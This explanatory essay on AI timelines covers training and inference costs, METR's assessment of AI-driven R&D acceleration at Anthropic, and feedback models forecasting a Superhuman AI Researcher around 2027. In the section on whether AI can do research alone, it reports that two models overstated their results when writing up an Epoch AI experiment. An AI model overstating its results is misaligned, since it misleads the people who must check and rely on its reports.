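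Compute still matters because researchers need it to test new methods. The final training run is only a small part of a developer's computing bill. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a 2026 rental price of $2 an hour, which puts the cost of the run at about $140 million. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis. Anthropic spent the rest on experiments, other training and serving customers.

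### The falling price of running AI

AI is also getting much cheaper to run. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

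The price falls fastest at first, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found declines of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and about threefold on a different one.

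These are prices, so they also depend on how much money AI companies are willing to lose. They cover only single test questions and leave out the repeated attempts and human checking that real work often needs.

Running costs are little help in predicting when the first AGI will exist, but they matter for definitions that include a price. Suppose the first system able to do every office job costs 100 times as much as the people it could replace. If its price fell 13-fold a year, it would come within LEAP's limit of five times the human cost after 14 months and match the human cost after about 22 months. If its price fell 4.7-fold a year, reaching those levels would take about two and three years. A lab could have an AGI by the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI a year or more before the system passed a cost-based test.

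### Why growth might slow around 2030

Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that the years up to about 2030 are unusually important, because the inputs to AI can't keep growing so fast for much longer. A few companies could afford a $10 billion training run, but two more tenfold increases would bring the cost to around a trillion dollars. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, could make perhaps five times as many by switching capacity from phones, but making 50 times as many would be very hard. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold in about four years, and there aren't enough talented researchers for every developer to keep growing at that rate.

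Todd concluded that either AI would become good enough by about 2028 to 2032 to pay for its own growth and help with the research, or progress would slow. He thought the two outcomes about equally likely, though on some days he would have given the first 30% and on others 80%.

The argument is easier to test as a yearly probability. Let *p* be the chance that any one tenfold step in effective compute brings AGI, and *s* the number of steps in a year. The chance of AGI arriving that year, if it hasn't already, is

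1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*

If *p* is 15% and there is one step a year, the yearly chance is also 15%. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by only 50% a year from 2031, their combined growth is 2.25-fold a year, about a third of a step, and the yearly chance falls to 5.6%.

The value of *p* is a guess, so the table tries three, starting from January 2027:

| Chance per tenfold step | AGI by the end of 2030 | Median without a slowdown | Median with a slowdown from 2031 |
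|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | August 2033 | April 2038 |
| 15% | 48% | April 2031 | October 2031 |
| 20% | 59% | February 2030 | February 2030 |

The slowdown barely changes the median for someone who already expects AGI by about 2031, but it adds nearly five years for someone slightly more sceptical. In every row, it makes a long wait more likely if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030. The argument can't show that AGI will arrive by 2030, because that depends on *p*, and we can't infer *p* from the limits on money, chips or staff.

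Recent spending supports the claim that growth must slow. The 2026 capital spending plans that Fortune reported in October for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta total about $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025, though not all of it is for AI. If the total kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would reach $7.8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current annual US output. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion. At that price, $7.8 trillion would buy about 200 gigawatts of data centers in a single year. The whole country uses about 480 gigawatts of electricity on average.

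Anthropic's growth can't last either. According to You's findings, its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Two more years at Anthropic's rate would take it from an annualised $40 billion to $640 billion, nearly as much as those four companies together planned to invest in 2026.

Growing revenue could postpone the limit. Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. His figures exclude Google's Gemini, and he thinks some of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. But to bring in several trillion dollars a year, AI would probably have to do a large share of the economy's work, and by then it might well count as AGI. Money may also buy less compute than it used to. Chip rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but then rose by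 30% in four months.

It is less certain that AI progress would slow as much as spending does. Anthropic could scale up a $140 million training run 100-fold for $14 billion, about a third of what it now spends on compute in a year, though it would have to take chips from customers or experiments. Algorithmic progress might also continue. If it stayed at sixfold a year while training compute didn't grow, the yearly chance in the 15% example would fall to about 12%, not 5.6%.

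That is the optimistic case, because researchers test new methods on the same chips and some of those methods only help in larger runs. AI could offset part of the loss by contributing to the research. In spring 2026 Todd thought that existing trends would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years, and that an acceleration could bring it in one or two. Without an acceleration, that means 2029 or 2030, just before he expects the growth behind those trends to run out.

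## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. But a month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own. Anthropic also removed most of METR's best evidence before publication, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI.

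### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The test scores included those of unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to try these models itself.

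Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with clear instructions and gradable results) about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their conclusion probably doesn't just reflect their expectations.

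The best public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to compare models that have taken different tests. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability score *C* and each test a difficulty *D* on the same scale. In the standard form of the theory, a model's expected result on a test is

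1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so a model doesn't need to take every test.

Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to the unofficial notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. To detect an acceleration, an analyst plots the scores over time, fits one straight line before a chosen date and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first. In an invented example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9.

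METR's main estimate of the ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the old rate, in the year to October 2026. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other choices in the analysis affect the result at least as much.

One choice is how to space the scale. As with time horizons, equal steps on the scale needn't mean equal improvements, so the analyst has to assume how task difficulty is distributed. Changing such assumptions gives ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most alternatives fit the data about equally well.

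The ratio also depends on which companies are included, and it falls to 1.4 with models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then carried on at its old pace. One could still argue this from the released models alone. METR found it especially useful to know when most of Anthropic's employees got access to a model, because that date puts released and unreleased models on one timeline.

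Progress has sped up this much before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's reference period begins a month earlier, so it falls almost entirely within the faster period. If the two indexes are comparable, Anthropic's pace in 2026 was more than three times the industry's pace in 2022 and 2023. But AI could do much less research at the time of the earlier speed-up, so an acceleration of this size is not in itself evidence that AI caused it.

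### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9 times. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered this guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

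METR was much more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic had given it internal figures for the compute used in each kind of training, so METR could check whether training runs had started to grow faster. The figures Kaplan published a month later are consistent with this, since they put most of the year's Claude models below 10²⁶ operations.

The interviews suggest one way AI might be helping. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

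AI was mostly helping people do research rather than doing it for them. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

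### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR controlled the conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. In the end, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe:

- key intermediate measures of progress;
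- estimates of algorithmic progress;
- details of the bottlenecks and of forecasts.

Outsiders can therefore read about the index and argue over the 1.9. They can't do the same for the 80%, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI, among other things (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Outsiders also can't check the claim about bottlenecks, which matters most for what happens next.

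Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the argument. Much of the unpublished evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and METR says its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to weigh it.

Anthropic said it cut the details because they could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made the report harder to check, and he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic's reason for the cuts is plausible, but outsiders can't verify it either.

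The report has other weaknesses, all of which METR disclosed. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the cuts.

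### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic's statements moved towards METR's estimate over the course of the year:

| When | Where | What Anthropic said about the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Documentation for Mythos Preview | "Well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI |
| August 2026 | Public risk report | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| About late September 2026 | Documentation for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
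| Early November 2026 | Filing for its share sale | It "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 10 November 2026 | Amended filing | It had met the threshold |

METR read a private version of the August report, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". That seems right, since readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

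The threshold comes from Anthropic's safety policy and, according to Cotra, has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of that research, not extra compute or other inputs.

The first condition includes expected progress, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without saying that its current models had doubled anything. It did so in its amended S-1 filing of 10 November, where it said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

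Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the report shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that the models of 15 July might plausibly have crossed it already, and agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

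In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of ability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

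A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If new ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort to keep a steady pace, and AI could be supplying some of that effort. DeepMind may also have sped up since October. But the October report contains measurements and the interview does not, so the report is the better evidence for now.

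DeepMind's success is also evidence against the idea that AI's help now decides which company leads. Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely accepted METR's findings, asks in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* how DeepMind's public models caught up with its competitors' if those competitors had better AI helping them. He concedes that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much as coding and experiments had. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

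The most dramatic figure comes from METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), which calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. The loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. OpenAI published its record of the loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) on 22 November. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the previous one, so the fall should have been slowing.

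Better methods are an obvious explanation, but the record does not show whether people or AI discovered them, since the curve would look the same if people had worked them out alone. Broader measures of OpenAI's models show no comparable acceleration, so a sevenfold improvement in predicting code does not imply a sevenfold improvement in AI. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it thought most of them were still to come.

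### Can AI do the research by itself?

AI models did poorly in direct tests of this in 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Two of the models had not seen the human method. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

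Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up. This makes them less useful as assistants too, because somebody has to check their work. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task either. They already knew about the human method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented it.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that people had already worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are a very small sample, but the outcome matches Anthropic's statement in April that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. It also matches the METR test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which was useful.

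All of this is consistent with METR's estimate. The tests measure what AI can do alone, whereas at Anthropic people choose the ideas and AI helps test them. A lab could double its pace with AI that never has a good idea if its researchers have plenty of ideas they had no time to test. But the tests count against the view that a Superhuman AI Researcher already existed among released models in mid-2026. There is little evidence about newer models, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

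### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR does. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they estimated on average that the best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold. METR gave these polls little weight. Even if the number were exact, Anthropic's models would not be improving 12 times faster.

The first reason is that people spend only part of their time on work that AI speeds up. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what this implies for a researcher's total output. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helped with nothing else. In a standard economic model, the labor uplift is then

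8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.8

The uplift hardly changes if researchers can shift their time between coding and other work. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would spend less time coding. AI must then have made coding 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code, and the uplift is 2.75. If extra code is a good substitute for other work, they would spend 83% of their time coding, AI would have to make coding only 4.8 times faster, and the uplift is 2.9.

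The quality of the code matters more. Kwa gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, but the trial had only ten programmers, so the true figure could easily have been 1.2 or 2.6. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, written because it is now easy or fun to write. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and it would be higher if AI also helps with reading, planning and analysis, as it presumably does.

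The second reason is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, who made his own assessment of Anthropic's surveys in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, uses a rough formula in which progress on methods is proportional to

labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With the same compute, an uplift of 2.5 makes methods improve only 1.7 times faster. Doubling their pace takes an uplift of 3.5.

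The third reason is that better methods are only part of AI progress, as in the AI 2027 scenario. If methods account for two thirds of ordinary progress and growth in training compute accounts for the rest, the overall speed-up is one third plus two thirds of the speed-up in methods.

| Labor uplift | Where it comes from | Speed-up in methods | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | OpenAI survey, as Tadepalli interprets it | 1.2 | 1.1 |
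| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate for Anthropic, spring 2026 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, spring 2026 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Even these figures are too high once a speed-up has lasted a while. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take a labor uplift of about 4 to 9 at first, and perhaps 10 after several months. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report.

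A tenfold uplift of this kind would be like every researcher doing everything, including thinking, reading and typing, ten times faster. That is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams get in each other's way. Tadepalli finds even a sevenfold uplift implausible. He calculates that at that level Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best AI, and he suspects that most of its researchers would disagree.

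OpenAI asked its researchers almost this question for *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. His figures fit the assumption that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. On that assumption, a team that loses 40% of its staff keeps about 77% of its output, so AI that makes up for the loss provides an uplift of 1.3. The answer about compute also implies an uplift of about 1.3.

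This figure is probably too low as a measure of AI's total help, because GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was already useful. OpenAI's staff may also have gained less than Anthropic's. But when the same kind of people answered a more concrete question, their figure was about a ninth of the one from the emoji polls, which is a good reason not to rely on the polls. The programmers in METR's early-2025 trial also misjudged their own speed, thinking AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

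### More compute for experiments

By these calculations, if AI alone has to explain most of a 1.9-fold acceleration, the necessary uplift is well above Kwa's estimate. Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments explains much of the difference. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is separate, and Tadepalli says METR did not rule it out.

He calculates that having twice as much experiment compute as the usual trend would provide makes overall progress 1.24 times faster, even with no help from AI. Combining this with an uplift of 2.5 in the formulas above gives

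1/3 + 2/3 × (2.5^0.55 × 2^0.45) = 1.8

This is close to METR's 1.9 and doesn't require anyone to work ten times faster, but it doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. It also assumes a doubling of experiment compute, which Anthropic has not reported.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) expects Anthropic to give its researchers more compute because it would be foolish not to. When AI lets researchers prepare more experiments, each additional chip becomes more valuable to them. If the cost of an extra chip stays constant, a company whose researchers become *K* times as productive should also give them *K* times as much compute. In Greenblatt's formula, methods then improve *K* times faster, with 55% of the credit going to labor and 45% to compute. Splitting METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute.

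Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) picks out some supporting remarks from Anthropic's staff. One researcher said that people could now "spam 10 ideas", and another that ideas and compute were the only remaining bottlenecks, not code. (An AI model writes Barlark, so the quotations may be inaccurate.)

The argument's weak point is its assumption about cost. Anthropic has to buy extra chips in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers, so each additional chip probably costs it more than the last. If so, AI would deserve a larger share of the credit. According to Barlark, Tadepalli accepts this but calculates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute before AI's share reached 80%.

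The public spending figures can't settle the matter. You's analysis found that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year since 2023, so experiment compute could have grown very quickly while staying on its usual trend. The total also includes the cost of serving customers, and that cost's share of the total may have changed.

Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought extra compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could reasonably credit AI with both the productivity gain and the extra compute. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have done so. Separating the two still matters for forecasts, because a company needs chips to run more copies of an AI, and it can't double its supply of chips whenever its researchers get faster.

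Anthropic could resolve much of this by publishing how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report this, along with the share of their research that AI performs and how well they oversee their agents. Testing Tadepalli's explanation would require figures that separate experiments from final training runs and go back to before October 2025.

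## Could that speed-up produce AGI in 2027?

It could, but by the end of 2027 AI would have to take over AI research and then build a system that beats human experts at nearly all other mental work. People who accept METR's report still disagree about how likely each step is and how long the second would take.

### The feedback argument

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, credits the mathematician I. J. Good with the basic idea that the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter. Whether progress keeps accelerating this way depends on whether the extra research done by better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of making discoveries as the easy ones are used up.

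Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Let *A* be the quality of the software, meaning how much a company gets out of each chip. A simple model is

percentage growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

Here *k* sets the starting speed, *a* is the gain from the extra research effort that better software supplies, and *b* measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. If *a* equals *b*, the two effects cancel and *A* grows exponentially, so each doubling takes the same time.

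Each time *A* doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(*a* − *b*). If *a* − *b* is 0.2, the growth rate rises by 15%, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If it is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| *a* − *b* | Three doublings (8-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
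| 0.2 | 10.5 months | 23 months | Infinite after 31 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 40 months | Steady doubling |
| −0.2 | 14 months | 81 months | Ever slower doubling |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so something that the model leaves out would have to slow the growth before the 31 months were up.

The sign of *a* − *b* makes little difference in the first year. An eightfold improvement takes 10.5 months in one case and 14 in the other, a gap that would be hard to detect with a noisy index of AI ability. Over a thousandfold improvement, the gap grows to almost five years. The sign therefore matters less for whether AI can take over research in 2027 than for how far AI improves in the months after it does.

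Automating research would also raise *k*, because a company could suddenly run far more AI researchers than it could ever hire human ones. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that this would make progress much faster even if progress never accelerated again.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Nobody has measured whether *a* − *b* is positive or negative for AI that does its own research, because no such AI exists. Davidson looks for clues in METR's report by splitting the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labor, that labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

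He now thinks that improvements in capability add much more labor than he used to believe. Anthropic's models made about two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, and METR's report implies that this produced much more extra labor than he would have expected.

Davidson has changed his mind only slightly about how much the extra labor helps. The pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that more labor is almost useless without more chips. But it doesn't test the milder view, which he finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration once progress reached several times today's pace. Another limit could be that some methods work only in larger training runs.

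He has slightly raised his estimate of how much capability a given research effort produces, because METR thought factors other than AI had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Overall, he considers METR's report evidence that progress will accelerate, but says it "could still go either way".

Davidson also has an answer for people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up. If Anthropic's progress doubled without much extra labor from AI, then each unit of research effort must have produced more than people thought, which also strengthens the loop. This doesn't follow if Anthropic added other inputs unusually fast, such as staff or compute for experiments. Karthik Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably did this by giving its researchers more compute than the usual trend. So the strength of the evidence depends partly on how much compute the researchers got, which Anthropic has not published.

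The equation also leaves out how long each trip around the loop takes. In the table's fastest case, the tenth doubling takes five weeks and the twentieth takes nine days, but a company has to train and test a new model before that model can do any research. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't approach infinity at a particular date unless this "generation time" rapidly shrinks towards zero. If every generation took three months, and successive generations were 2, 3, 4 and 5 times better than the one before, growth would be faster than exponential, but AI would still be only 120 times better after a year. Ord concludes that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply.

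In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested something similar using the AI Futures Project's latest model. If a company waited 60 days before using each new AI model for research, superintelligence would arrive 126 days later. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the company has to wait again for later models, but it stays fairly short because researchers meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

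In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI will become central to its own development, but he thinks friction will undermine the assumptions behind a runaway loop. He argues that as a company uses more agents and compute on a problem, the agents increasingly repeat one another and waste more effort. He also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress becomes harder as scientists understand more about intelligence. In the equation, waste makes *a* smaller and the complexity brake makes *b* larger. Lambert doesn't say by how much, so his argument gives reason to doubt a large positive value but doesn't show that the value is negative.

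### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project simulates the feedback in more detail, starting from the present, when people still do much of the research. Its model repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the share of coding tasks that AI can do, and add up the work of human and AI coders.
2. Combine this coding labor with the compute available for experiments and with research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, to find how fast methods improve.
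3. Multiply the gains from better methods by training compute to get effective compute, which determines how capable the next AI is.
4. Use the more capable AI to do more of the coding and choose better experiments.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added simulated training runs to its forecasting model, because a new method only helps once a company has trained an AI with it. This made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts.

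The model omits some factors that would make AGI arrive earlier and others that would make it arrive later. It leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design and manufacture of chips. It also assumes that training data improves in step with methods. Eli Lifland thought that modelling data properly would make his dates a bit later, at least where AI can't generate good training data for itself. His colleague Brendan Halstead worried that an idealised model might miss steps that have to happen one after another. He gave a 25% chance that such steps would keep the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI at least six months apart.

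*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum version of the post that introduced the model, says that its authors base their views only partly on modelling. They use a model because there are too many considerations to combine in one's head, and because they think extending trends has probably worked better in the past than intuition alone.

### From METR's figures to a date

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same answer. METR's main estimate is 1.9 times the old pace, an increase of 0.9. AI's guessed share of that increase is 80%, or about 0.7, which alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

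By Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress takes a labor uplift of about 3.7.

The 1.7 figure surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The low probability seems to follow from his August inputs, which imply a coding uplift of only about 2.5 by November. Under Greenblatt's formula, that uplift would produce an overall speed-up of only 1.4, even if AI had helped with all research work as much as with coding.

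Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Kokotajlo had used one of Greenblatt's private estimates in choosing his own, so their errors are not fully independent. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake by changing its inputs and structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the full model.

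| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Staff's own estimates of their speed-up keep growing exponentially | Mid 2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent pace | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point, using staff estimates | Each point on the index adds more help than the last | December 2027 |
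| Uplift per index point, ignoring staff estimates | The same, but with no meaningful automation until a year ago | July 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Software improvements alone are enough for runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, filtered | AI caused a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

There are two dates for research taste because one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs and the other doesn't. This method assumes that the recent pace will last, but not that AI will speed research up any further, so it's useful to someone who doubts the feedback argument. Davidson's toy model isn't, because its result of superintelligence in about a year depends on the feedback being strong enough, which is what that person doubts.

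The labor uplift method gives the latest date even though it relies on the staff polls, whose estimates are probably far too high. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that problem but also think assuming exponential growth may be too cautious.

Six of the seven dates fall in 2027, but they are not independent, because nearly all of the new evidence comes from one company and several methods use the same figures. If AI caused much less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR guessed, the filtered model and at least one version of the uplift calculation would be wrong. The staff polls affect two of the other dates.

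### How the filtering works

The February date is the earliest and comes from the most elaborate method. The forecasters give the model a range of values for each uncertain input. The computer picks one value from each range, simulates the future that follows, and repeats this many times. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched METR's figures. In half of those, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027.

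In the typical surviving simulation, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, three months after the calculation was published and earlier than any of the simple methods suggests. The model also includes a further speed-up as AI does more of the work, which the research taste extrapolation leaves out.

There is some evidence for such good taste. Halstead mentioned in August that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results from the testing group P-Zero Research, though only on tasks with checkable answers. The useless evaluations that models designed for METR are evidence against it.

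Lifland and colleagues tried a stricter filter that also required AI's speed-up to have been 1.2 in May. This moved the dates later, because the speed-up had grown less sharply in the remaining simulations. Even so, growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means that AI's contribution (the amount above 1) was multiplied by 3.5. At that rate, the speed-up would reach about 3.5 in May 2027 and nearly 10 by November.

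Filtering keeps the model's structure but discards most of its simulations. The model may have given the event less than a 4% chance because its inputs were wrong, and then filtering is a sensible way to correct them. But its structure may also be wrong, and then the few simulations that happen to match November's figure are weak evidence about February's.

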